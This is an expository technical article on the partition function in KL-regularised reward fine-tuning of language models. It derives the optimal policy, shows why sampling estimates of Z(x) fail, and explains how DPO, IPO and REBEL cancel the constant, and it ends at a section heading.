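# The partition function in reward-based fine-tuning of language models from offline data

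## What is the partition function, and why does it appear in fine-tuning?

A partition function is a normalising constant. It is the sum of a collection of positive weights, and dividing each weight by it gives probabilities that sum to one. The name comes from statistical physics, where the weights belong to the states of a physical system. In language model fine-tuning, the weights belong to possible responses, and the partition function appears when developers train a model to earn a higher reward while keeping it close to the model they started from. This training problem has an exact solution that can be derived in a few lines of algebra. The solution contains one partition function for every prompt, and each is a sum over every text the model could write. Much of the design of current methods, including the popular Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), comes from the effort to reach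 the solution without computing that sum.

### The objective

A language model receives a prompt x and writes a response y one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This probability distribution over responses is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores. We can sample responses from a policy and also compute the probability it gives to any particular response, including one written by a person or another model.

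The reward r(x,y) is a number that scores a response y to a prompt x. It may come from a reward model, which is a network that predicts how people would judge the response, or from a check, such as measuring the share of unit tests that a program passes.

Maximising only the average reward produces a bad model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that such a model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and so writes the same text every time. They distinguish this collapse from better-known problems with reinforcement learning, because it would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a practical reason not to maximise reward alone, which is that a learned reward model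 is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. For each prompt, then, the objective is to find the policy that maximises

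J(π) = E_π[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The number β sets how heavily distance from the reference counts against reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, because moving a given distance then requires a larger gain in reward. Since β converts distance into units of reward, if every reward grows tenfold, β must also grow tenfold for the solution to stay the same.

### The optimal policy

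Putting both terms of the objective under one average gives

J(π) = E_π[ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Now take −β out as a factor and write r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β), so that the reward moves inside the fraction:

J(π) = −β E_π[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between π and something else. The obstacle is that the "something else", the bottom of the fraction, isn't a probability distribution. It gives each response a positive weight, its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), and nothing makes these weights sum to one. Their sum is the partition function:

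Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Equivalently, Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's own responses. Dividing the weights by it produces a proper distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

and the division costs only a correction term outside the average, since Z(x) is the same for every y:

J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(x)

The second term does not depend on π. The first is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix and credit the result to earlier work. The proof in *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a paper on learning to reason from demonstrations, ends in the form above, and Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states it as an identity that holds for every policy. Any policy therefore falls short of the optimal objective value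 by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*.

The derivation allows π to be any distribution, but a neural network with a fixed number of parameters may be unable to represent π*. The optimal policy only reweights responses that the reference policy can already produce, so a response with reference probability zero keeps probability zero, however high its reward.

Setting π = π* in the identity leaves J(π*) = β log Z(x). The normalizing constant in the formula for π* therefore also determines the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach on that prompt, given the reference policy and the penalty. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) calls β log Z(x) the optimal value function and writes it V*(x).

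A prompt with only three possible responses shows the sizes involved. Let β be 0.25.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Weight | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 1.85 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 54.60 | 2.73 | 0.52 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | 5.28 | 1.00 |

Z is about 5.28, and β log Z is about 0.416. Response C contributes more than half of Z, although the reference policy generates it only one time in twenty. The reference policy scores 0.175 on the objective, which is its mean reward, because its penalty is zero. A policy that always generated C would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.25 × log 20, or about 0.749, so it would score 0.251. The optimal policy has a mean reward of 0.692 and a penalty of 0.276, so it scores 0.416, which equals β log Z.

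The solution is sensitive to β. At β = 1 the optimal probabilities are about 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, not far from the reference, and V* is 0.22. At β = 0.1 response C has 97% of the probability and V* rises to 0.70. In general V* lies between the reference policy's mean reward and the highest available reward. It approaches the mean reward as β becomes very large and the highest reward as β shrinks to zero.

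The mathematics predates its use on language models. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, trace the exponential reweighting to work on control by Todorov in 2006 and Levine in 2018. Korbak and colleagues note that Jaques and co-authors had used the penalised objective in sequence models by 2017. Korbak and colleagues' own contribution was to interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, π* is the posterior, and Z is the marginal probability of the evidence, which Bayesian statisticians have long found hard to compute. On this interpretation, choosing the target distribution is separate from approximating it with a model, which can be done in more than one way.

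### Fitting the solution one response at a time

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x,y) − β log Z(x) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The fraction on the right is the response's probability under the optimal policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and its logarithm is the log-ratio. Given Z(x), the left side can be computed for any scored response. It measures how far the response's probability should move, and in which direction. A response should become more likely exactly when its reward exceeds β log Z(x). In the example, the left side is −0.416 for A, 0.084 for B and 0.584 for C, so A should become less likely, B slightly more likely and C much more likely.

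The equation also shows why a single score is hard to interpret without the constant. Adding 10 to every reward on a prompt doesn't change which policy is best, because β log Z(x) also rises by 10 and the two cancel. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among reward functions that differ only by a shift for each prompt, exactly one equals β times the log-ratio of a probability distribution to the reference policy. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any of them gives that function. Response B's score of 0.5 calls for a small increase in its probability because V* is 0.416. On a prompt where the reference policy did better and V* was 0.7, the same score would call for a decrease.

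If Z(x) were known, training could aim straight at the equation. Replace π* by the model under training, π_θ, where θ denotes its parameters, and penalise the squared difference between the two sides:

loss(x,y) = ( r(x,y) − β log Z(x) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )²

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, describe this as the most direct regression that the closed-form solution permits. The loss uses a prompt, one response, its reward, its probability under the reference policy (computed once and stored) and its probability under the current model. It doesn't need a second response for comparison. It also doesn't need a record of how the response y was generated, because the target r − β log Z(x) doesn't depend on that. As Cheng and colleagues put it, two records with the same contents give the same loss and the same gradient even if they came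 from different models.

This independence holds for each record, but the total loss is a sum over the records in the dataset. The source of the data therefore affects which responses appear and how often, and so which errors add most to the loss. According to Zhang, the source stops mattering if the data cover every possible response and the model can represent π*, because the loss is then zero only at π*. This is an ideal case, since no dataset covers every possible text. When the model can't represent π*, fitting and reward maximisation may lead to different policies. Maximising J means minimising KL(π_θ‖π*), an average over the model's own responses, while the regression minimises a squared log-ratio averaged over the data.

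### Why not just sample during training?

Matrenok and colleagues use "policy fitting" for methods that aim at the known solution, and "policy improvement" for methods like Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In policy improvement, the model being trained writes responses, a reward function scores them, and a gradient step raises the probability of those that did better than some baseline and lowers the probability of the rest. The cycle then repeats with new responses. PPO, as usually applied to language models, subtracts the penalty from the reward, so that each response's reward becomes r − β log(π_θ/π_ref), while GRPO adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term.

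These methods don't need to compute the partition function. They increase J(π) by following its gradient, and in the identity J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(x), the last term doesn't depend on π, so its gradient is zero. However, they do need fresh samples. The objective averages over the policy's own responses, and the policy changes at every step, so responses from earlier steps come from the wrong distribution. According to Matrenok and colleagues, sampling before each gradient step means running copies of the model for generation alongside the training system, which adds both cost and engineering work.

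Researchers use the terms for different kinds of data loosely, so they are defined here. On-policy data are responses from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy data come from an earlier version or a different model, often the reference policy. Offline data are a fixed dataset that exists before training begins and can come from any source, including people, a stronger model, or an unrecorded mixture. A response's category can change during training. In the scheme of Cheng and colleagues, a batch is on-policy in the round in which the model generates it and off-policy if it is reused in a later round.

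One attraction of offline training is that it avoids sampling from the model in the training loop, which is how Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO. Another is that it can use an existing collection of scored responses as it stands. Cheng and colleagues describe how the common recipe for reasoning models discards much of its data. It first imitates good demonstrations, leaving out the bad ones, and then switches to reinforcement learning, which drops the demonstrations and replaces each batch of the model's own attempts with the next. They trained with a loss of the kind above, using an estimated constant, and compared runs that kept past attempts in the training pool with runs that kept none. Keeping them raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks by 1.87 percentage points, and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts by 3.72 points. This result comes from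 one research group and used rewards that a program can check, but it suggests that old responses are still useful for training.

Zhang's reason for using offline data has less to do with saving resources. When a language model works as an agent, using tools over episodes that last minutes and end at unpredictable times, strictly on-policy data may not exist. The machines that generate responses keep using an old copy of the model while the trainer updates the parameters. Even with identical parameters, the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities. The usual correction weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the policy that generated it. Over long responses, these ratios become so extreme that practitioners cap them, which biases the update.

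A test pass rate or a rating on a scale already scores a single response. DPO and related methods compare responses to the same prompt, so the term containing Z(x) cancels, but they must first turn these scores into comparisons. The squared loss could use the scores directly if Z(x) were known.

### What a wrong constant does

A rough value of the constant can produce targets that no policy can match, even though the error shifts all the targets for a prompt equally and preserves their order. In the three-response example, the true value is 0.416. If we instead use the mean reward under the reference policy, 0.175, which is easy to estimate and a common baseline in reinforcement learning, the targets become −0.175 for A, 0.325 for B and 0.825 for C. Multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(target/β) gives the probability its target implies, which is 0.35 for A, 0.92 for B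 and 1.36 for C. These values sum to about 2.6 instead of 1, and the one for C exceeds 1 on its own.

An identity in Zhang explains the gap of 0.241 between the two constants: β log Z(x) equals the reference policy's mean reward plus β KL(π_ref‖π*). The mean reward is therefore too low on every prompt where the reference policy is not already optimal, and the error is largest where the two policies differ most. A constant that is too low by δ multiplies every implied probability by exp(δ/β). At β = 0.1, substituting the mean reward in the same example makes the implied probabilities sum to about 198.

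Since no policy can satisfy all three targets, training settles on a compromise that depends on the data. If A, B and C appear equally often, the squared loss is smallest at probabilities of about 0.20, 0.36 and 0.44. If they appear as often as the reference policy generates them, the minimum moves to about 0.30, 0.46 and 0.24, which gives C, the best response, less than half the probability it should have. With the correct constant, both datasets lead to 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, because one policy meets all three targets and therefore minimizes the loss however often each response appears. The loss was attractive for data of mixed origin because its result didn't depend on these frequencies, and a wrong constant removes that advantage.

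This mistake can also reverse the direction of an update. A response scoring 0.3 is below the true threshold of 0.416 and should become less likely, but using 0.175 as the threshold makes it more likely. With one response per prompt, the mistake can't be detected from the loss. If B is the only response in the data for this prompt, the loss falls to zero when the policy produces B 92% of the time, although the optimal share is 35%.

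## Why can the partition function not simply be estimated by sampling?

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses to a prompt, and the ordinary way to find an average is to take a sample. A developer could generate n responses from π_ref, score each one, and compute

Ẑ(x) = (1/n) Σ_i exp(r_i/β)

Papers often call the partition function intractable without discussing whether it could be estimated by sampling. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to choose β, gives the size of the response space as the reason. That size rules out computing Z(x) by adding up every term, but it has little to do with whether sampling works. Sampling fails when the average depends on responses so rare that no sample of practical size contains one. Offline data add a separate difficulty, because a dataset written by people or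 by another model isn't a sample from the reference policy.

### The sum over responses

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^500 different responses of exactly 100 tokens, and Z(x) has a term for each of them. Matrenok and colleagues shorten the sum by grouping together all responses that earn the same reward. Within a group, exp(r/β) is the same for every response, so it comes out as a common factor. What remains is the group's total reference probability, which is the chance P_ref(r|x) that a sampled response earns reward r:

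Z(x) = Σ_r exp(r/β) Σ_{y: r(x,y)=r} π_ref(y|x) = Σ_r P_ref(r|x) exp(r/β)

This reordering is valid because no term is negative and the possible responses are countable, since a language model stops after finitely many tokens with probability 1.

The right-hand side is the moment generating function of the reference policy's rewards, evaluated at t = 1/β. For a random quantity r, this function is M(t) = E[exp(t·r)]. Z(x) therefore depends on the responses only through the distribution of their rewards. In the three-response example from the previous section, we could split response A into a million different responses with a combined probability of 0.70 and a reward of 0 each, and Z would still be 5.28. Matrenok and colleagues point out that if M is finite around t = 0, its values there determine the whole reward distribution. A closed formula for Z therefore requires knowing that distribution.

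The number of possible responses doesn't decide how well sampling works, either. A survey of a thousand people estimates average income about as well in a country of a hundred million as in a country of one million, and its error depends on how unequal incomes are. Here the error depends on how unequal the values of exp(r/β) are. The square of exp(r/β) is exp(2r/β), whose average is M(2/β), so the standard deviation of Ẑ as a fraction of Z is

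std(Ẑ)/Z = sqrt( ( M(2/β)/M(1/β)² − 1 ) / n )

In the three-response example, the quantity in the inner brackets is about 4.9, so an estimate of Z from 100 samples has a relative error of 22%. Multiplying this by β gives an error of about 0.055 in β log Z, whose true value is 0.416.

### Rare responses and the Gaussian case

Suppose that the reference policy's rewards on a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying the Gaussian density by exp(r/β) and completing the square gives

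exp( −(r − μ)²/(2σ²) ) · exp(r/β) = exp( μ/β + σ²/(2β²) ) · exp( −(r − μ − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) )

The last factor is another Gaussian curve of the same width, centred at μ + σ²/β. Integrating over r therefore leaves only the factor before it:

Z = exp( μ/β + σ²/(2β²) ), and so β log Z = μ + σ²/(2β)

The responses that contribute most to Z have rewards near the centre of the shifted curve, μ + σ²/β, which is σ/β standard deviations above the reference policy's mean. The shifted curve is also the distribution of rewards under the optimal policy. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, its centre is ten standard deviations above the reference mean, and a response sampled from π_ref scores at least that high with probability 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴.

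The error of the estimate follows from the general formula. For Gaussian rewards M(2/β) is exp(2μ/β + 2σ²/β²), and dividing it by Z² leaves exp(σ²/β²). The mean cancels. Training needs log Ẑ, and when Ẑ is close to Z, log Ẑ is approximately log Z + (Ẑ − Z)/Z. Its standard deviation is then the relative error of Ẑ:

std(log Ẑ) ≈ sqrt( ( exp(σ²/β²) − 1 ) / n )

Matrenok and colleagues derive this formula and note that it holds only when n is much larger than exp(σ²/β²). With fewer samples, Ẑ is usually far from Z, and the straight-line approximation to the logarithm is inaccurate. The error in the regression target is β times the value above.

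| σ/β | Chance that a sample exceeds μ + σ²/β | exp(σ²/β²) − 1 | std(log Ẑ) with n = 1,000 | n for std(log Ẑ) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.7 | 0.04 | 170 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 54 | 0.23 | 5,400 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 8,100 | n too small | 810,000 |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | n too small | 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ |

Matrenok and colleagues base their case against estimation on the bottom row, where σ = 1 and β = 0.1. They say a reasonable signal-to-noise ratio would require e^100 samples per prompt, which they round to 10^40. The correct value of e^100 is about 2.7 × 10^43, and even with that many samples, the error would be as large as Z.

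Variance may overstate the number of samples needed, because most of it comes from extremely rare samples with enormous values. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient to estimate an average under one distribution accurately using samples from another. Here KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. For Z(x), these are π* and π_ref respectively. With Gaussian rewards, KL(π*‖π_ref) is σ²/(2β²), so the exponent is half the one that variance suggests. At σ/β = 3, the requirement falls from thousands of samples to roughly 90. At σ/β = 10, it falls to e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, which is still far too many to draw.

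The quantity exp(σ²/β²) − 1 in the variance is also the χ² divergence of π* from π_ref. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives lower bounds on the sample size in terms of both this divergence and KL, without assuming a large sample. By either measure, Z becomes harder to estimate as the optimal policy moves further from the reference.

### An estimate that is usually too low

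Ẑ equals Z on average for any number of samples, but log Ẑ is below log Z on average. The logarithm flattens as its argument grows, so an overestimate of Z raises log Ẑ by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. Jensen's inequality states this in general:

E[log Ẑ] ≤ log E[Ẑ] = log Z

For large n, the shortfall is about (exp(σ²/β²) − 1)/(2n), which is half the square of the standard deviation, so it is minor when the standard deviation is small. At σ/β = 2 and 1,000 samples, the shortfall is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.23.

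The shortfall is serious when there are few samples. With a single sample, β log Ẑ = r, so the estimate is on average the reference policy's mean reward, whose faults the previous section described. In the three-response example, ten samples don't include response C about 60% of the time, and β log Ẑ then averages 0.23. If C appears once, the average is 0.51. Over all sets of ten samples, the average is 0.36, below the true value of 0.416, and a typical estimate is well below both.

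A simple bound shows how far short an estimate can fall. Since Ẑ is an average of n positive numbers, the largest of which is exp(r_max/β),

r_max − β log n ≤ β log Ẑ ≤ r_max

where r_max is the best reward in the sample. The estimate can never exceed the best reward seen. Take σ = 1 and β = 0.1, where the true value of β log Z is μ + 5. The best of 1,000 samples typically scores about μ + 3.2, which places the estimate between μ + 2.5 and μ + 3.2. A developer who repeated the procedure would get similar numbers each time and might take the agreement for accuracy. It takes 3.5 million samples on average to find even one response that scores above μ + 5.

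The bias has the same direction on every prompt, so a larger training set doesn't average it away, and the threshold for raising a response's probability stays too low.

### The scale and shape of the rewards

The error depends on σ and β only through their ratio, so the figure of 10^43 applies to σ/β = 10 and would change with the scale of the reward model. Matrenok and colleagues treat values of β around 0.1 or lower as typical, but ArmoRM, the reward model in their chat experiments, produces scores on a much smaller scale than σ = 1 would suggest. The mean scores of their models, before and after training, all lie between about 0.12 and 0.20. If σ were 0.03 on some prompt, for example, the ratio at β = 0.1 would be 0.3, and ten samples would bring std(log Ẑ) just under 0.1.

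Estimation is easy here because the optimal policy barely differs from the reference. With Gaussian rewards, the optimal policy raises the mean reward by σ²/β, which is only 0.009 in this illustration. Matrenok and colleagues' best training runs with a Llama model gained about 0.05 on one of two chat datasets. A gain that large would require β = 0.018, so σ/β would be 1.7 and the same accuracy would take about 1,500 samples. The ratio σ/β is the gain in mean reward measured in standard deviations, so aiming for a smaller gain makes Z easier to estimate, but changing the units of the reward does not.

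The right tail of the reward distribution also matters. If the probability of high rewards falls off only exponentially, with a scale of β or more, then Z, the average of exp(r/β), is infinite. Matrenok and colleagues show that a cap on the reward prevents this, because Z can't exceed the value of exp(r/β) at the cap. A cap also limits the noise. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) lies between 1 and R = exp(1/β), and the relative variance of a single sample can't exceed (R − 1)²/(4R). At β = 0.1 this limit is about 5,500, compared with 2.7 × 10^43 for the Gaussian with σ = 1. A reference policy would reach the limit if it earned a reward of 1 about once in 22,000 responses and 0 the rest of the time.

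For most bounded reward distributions, Z is much easier to estimate than in this worst case. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the relative variance at β = 0.1 is 4, and 400 samples reduce std(log Ẑ) to 0.1. The Gaussian formula with the same standard deviation, 0.29, would give a relative variance of about 4,200, which is about a thousand times too high. With pass/fail rewards, the only unknown is the reference policy's pass rate.

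Matrenok and colleagues show that sampling is impractical when the optimal policy depends on responses many standard deviations above the reference policy's mean. They also claim that any distribution with an infinite right tail behaves at least as badly as the Gaussian, which is too strong because a tail that falls faster than a Gaussian's gives less noise at small β. Nor does the claim cover rewards that have a maximum, such as the test pass rate in their own coding experiment, which cannot exceed 1.

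### Data from another source

So far every sample has come from π_ref, but an offline dataset may contain only one response per prompt, written by a person or a different model. The rewards of such responses don't follow P_ref(r|x).

Averaging exp(r/β) over responses that were not sampled from the reference policy generally gives the wrong value of Z, however many responses are used. Suppose the rewards of a stronger model and the reference policy on a prompt are Gaussian with the same spread, but the stronger model's mean is higher by Δ. Using the stronger model's responses would overestimate β log Z by exactly Δ. Training would then lower the probability of many responses that are better than almost anything the reference policy writes. In one of the datasets that Matrenok and colleagues used, the responses came from a more capable model, and their rewards fell in the sparse right tail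 of the reference policy's reward distribution.

With one response per prompt, the sample average that estimates the partition function has only one term, so Ẑ = exp(r/β). The regression target r − β log Ẑ is then r − r = 0 for every response in the dataset. The reference policy already satisfies these targets, so training changes nothing. Pooling responses across prompts doesn't help, because each prompt has its own reward distribution and its own partition function.

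In principle, reweighting can correct for the source. If a policy q generated the responses, and q can produce everything that π_ref can, then

Z(x) = E_q[ ( π_ref(y|x) / q(y|x) ) exp(r(x,y)/β) ]

A good choice of q would give a better estimate than sampling from the reference. If q were π*, the expression in the average would equal Z(x) for every response, so one sample would be enough. But the formula requires q(y|x), which no one can compute for human writers or for an unrecorded mixture of models. Even when q is known, the probability ratios become extreme over long responses, as they do in off-policy reinforcement learning.

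The practical remedy is to generate new responses from π_ref. Because π_ref and the reward function stay fixed, the developer can do this once, before training, and the training loop needs no sampling. It can still take a lot of compute, since drawing 1,000 samples for each of 50,000 prompts means generating and scoring 50 million responses. Scoring also requires a reward function that can be run on new text, such as a reward model or a set of unit tests. If the rewards exist only as a file of human ratings, the developer would need to collect more ratings or train a reward model first.

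### Estimates from base-model samples

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, estimate Z in exactly this way. Their aim is to find how much reward any method could gain for a given KL divergence from the reference, so that developers can see how close their own training comes. Averaging r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z over π* and then over π_ref, and subtracting, removes log Z and gives

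E_π*[r] − E_π_ref[r] = β ( KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*) )

The optimal policy π*'s gain in mean reward over π_ref equals the covariance, under π_ref, between r and exp(r/β)/Z, so it can be estimated from reference samples without sampling from π*. The same samples give an estimate of the KL divergence, which is the estimated mean reward of π* divided by β, minus log Ẑ, where Ẑ is the estimate of Z. Repeating the calculation for many values of β traces out the trade-off between reward and divergence.

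Monteiro Paes and colleagues applied this to a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, and to a 1-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts. In their convergence tests, with β from 0.05 to 5, the estimated gain typically settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. For the full trade-off curve, they took 10,000 samples per prompt and varied β from 0.01 to 10. Curves from 1,000 and 10,000 samples were nearly identical over most of their length, while curves from 10 or 100 samples underestimated the achievable reward and stopped short of the highest divergences. They list slow convergence at small β as a limitation.

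The curve stops early because the estimate represents π* by reweighting the n sampled responses. Its KL divergence therefore can't exceed log n, which it reaches when one response has all the weight. This limit is 2.3 for 10 samples, 6.9 for 1,000 and 9.21 for 10,000. On the safety task the curve ends at a divergence of 9.14, so the sample size probably set that endpoint.

The ceiling also affects one of the main findings of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, that best-of-N is close to optimal at every divergence. Best-of-N generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. On the safety task, it reached a gain of 2.72, close to the largest estimated gain of 2.76, while the best GRPO and PPO runs reached 2.12 and 2.08. But near the ceiling, the estimated optimal policy gives almost all its weight to the best of 10,000 samples, as does best-of-N with N = 10,000, so their close agreement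 there follows partly from the estimation method. The evidence is stronger at lower divergences, where adding samples no longer changes the curve.

Fitting a policy to single responses requires a more accurate estimate of Z(x) than drawing this curve does. Random errors on individual prompts largely cancel in the curve because it summarises a whole set of prompts, but they remain in the regression loss, which uses a separate Z(x) for each prompt.

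## How do pairs and groups of responses cancel the partition function?

The difficulty of estimating Z(x) matters only if a training method needs its value. Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting the log-ratio identity for one response from the identity for another cancels it. DPO does this with pairs of responses, and newer methods extend the idea to larger groups. These methods need at least two responses per prompt, and they can train only on the differences between those responses.

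### Two responses to one prompt

The identity r(x,y) − β log Z(x) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) holds for every response to a prompt. Subtracting its form for a response y₂ from its form for another response y₁ leaves

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) )

In the three-response example, with β = 0.25, the terms on the right are 0.584 for C and 0.084 for B, which differ by 0.5, the gap between their rewards. Using the wrong constant of 0.175 would raise both by the same amount, so they would still differ by 0.5. A wrong constant therefore can't affect a method that fits only differences.

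It helps to have a short symbol for β times the log-ratio of the model under training:

h(y) = β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward because, at the optimal policy, it equals the true reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

### DPO

A preference dataset records which of two responses a person preferred, without a score for either. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, links preferences to rewards by assuming that

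P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u))

With the rewards in the example, people would prefer C to B 62% of the time and C to A 73% of the time. Before DPO, the usual procedure was to fit a reward model to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood and then train the policy on that reward model with PPO.

The Bradley-Terry formula contains only a difference of rewards, which is exactly what the subtraction expresses in terms of policies. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy expression in place of the reward difference, so the probability of each recorded preference depends only on the policy and the reference. Maximising the likelihood of the data then means minimising

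loss_DPO = −log σ( h(y_w) − h(y_l) )

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other one. A gradient step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with the same weight β σ(h(y_l) − h(y_w)) on both. This weight starts at β/2, since h is zero everywhere while the policy still equals the reference, and it shrinks as h(y_w) pulls ahead of h(y_l). Training needs no separate reward model and no sampling. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did, and matched or beat it on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

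DPO needs two responses per prompt so that Z(x) cancels. Its use of preferences instead of scores is a separate choice. KTO uses labels such as a thumbs-up on a single response, which leave Z(x) in the formula, so it needs a stand-in for Z(x). A method can also subtract the formulas for two responses to cancel Z(x) and still use their numerical scores.

The Bradley-Terry assumption has a drawback of its own. If many people label the same pair, the loss is smallest when σ(h(y_w) − h(y_l)) equals the share who preferred y_w. With only one label per pair, that share is 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the gap in h grows without limit. Azar and co-authors proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to avoid this assumption. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), they found in a synthetic experiment that DPO could overfit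 where IPO did not. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

loss_IPO = ( h(y_w) − h(y_l) − 1/2 )²

The target gap is finite and the same for every pair, as if each preferred response had scored half a point more than the other. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a model can fit this target perfectly and still assign the preferred response the lower probability, if the reference policy favoured the other response strongly enough. The same can happen with methods other than IPO, because the optimal policy reweights the reference policy and doesn't rank responses by reward alone.

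### REBEL

If scores are available, we can regress on their differences directly. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, begin with the squared loss for one response, observe that it contains Z(x), and subtract a second response to get

loss_REBEL = ( [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)] − [h(y₁) − h(y₂)] )²

Suppose this loss is zero for every pair of responses to a prompt. Then h(y) = r(x,y) + c(x) for some c(x) that doesn't depend on the response. The policy's probabilities must also sum to one:

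Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( (r(x,y) + c(x))/β ) = exp(c(x)/β) · Z(x) = 1

so c(x) has to be −β log Z(x), and the policy is π*. A language model's probabilities sum to one by construction, because it normalises its distribution over next tokens at every step. The correct constant therefore comes out of the fit without anyone computing it, as long as the data link all the responses together.

Gao and colleagues designed REBEL to run in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates one response to each prompt, and the second comes either from the same policy or from a fixed dataset. The current policy also serves as the reference for that round. Solving a round exactly multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and renormalises them, so after n such rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(nr/β), where π_ref is the starting model. This is the optimal policy for a penalty of strength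 β/n, so repeated rounds gradually relax the penalty. Matrenok and colleagues treat only the first round as policy fitting, with the reference fixed. This single-round version can use offline pairs.

The loss does not need a critic, the network that PPO trains to predict rewards, which can be as large as the policy. On a summarisation task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, REBEL outperformed PPO, DPO and two simpler policy-gradient methods. In these experiments the model generated new responses between rounds, so the advantage over offline DPO comes from fresh data as well as the different loss.

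### Leaving the constant free

With n responses to a prompt, define the residual of each as its reward minus its value of h:

u_i = r_i − h_i

If V*(x) = β log Z(x) were known, the squared loss from the first section would be the sum of (u_i − V*(x))². Suppose instead that we replace V*(x) with an unknown constant c, free to take a different value on each prompt, and choose whichever value makes the loss smallest. The best c is the average residual ū, and substituting it gives

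min_c Σ_i (u_i − c)² = Σ_i (u_i − ū)² = (1/n) Σ_{i<j} (u_i − u_j)²

The middle expression is n times the variance of the residuals. The right side is a sum over all pairs, and each u_i − u_j is the quantity that REBEL squares. For n = 2, this equals half of REBEL's loss, so regressing on reward differences is the same as regressing on single scores with the constant left free.

We can check this on the example with one copy each of A, B and C. When the policy equals the reference, h is zero and the residuals are the rewards, 0, 0.5 and 1. Their squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.5, and the pair formula gives (0.25 + 0.25 + 1)/3, which is also 0.5. At the optimal policy, all three residuals equal β log Z, which is 0.416, so the loss is zero.

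Now set n = 1. The average residual is the single residual itself, so

min_c (u₁ − c)² = 0

whatever the policy is. The gradient is zero too, so training changes nothing. If the dataset contains only response B, the reference policy, which produces it 25% of the time, fits perfectly with c = 0.5. The optimal share of 35% fits with c = 0.416, and the loss is the same for both.

The partition function blocks the use of single scored responses because each response supplies one equation, h(y) = r(x,y) − c(x), with two unknowns, h(y) and c(x). Adding more prompts with one response each doesn't solve the problem, since every new prompt adds its own constant c(x). A second response to the same prompt helps because it adds an equation without adding a constant. With single responses, a developer has to restrict the constant, for example by learning one function that predicts it on every prompt,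 or by changing the reward so that the constant's value is known.

### Methods that use the variance

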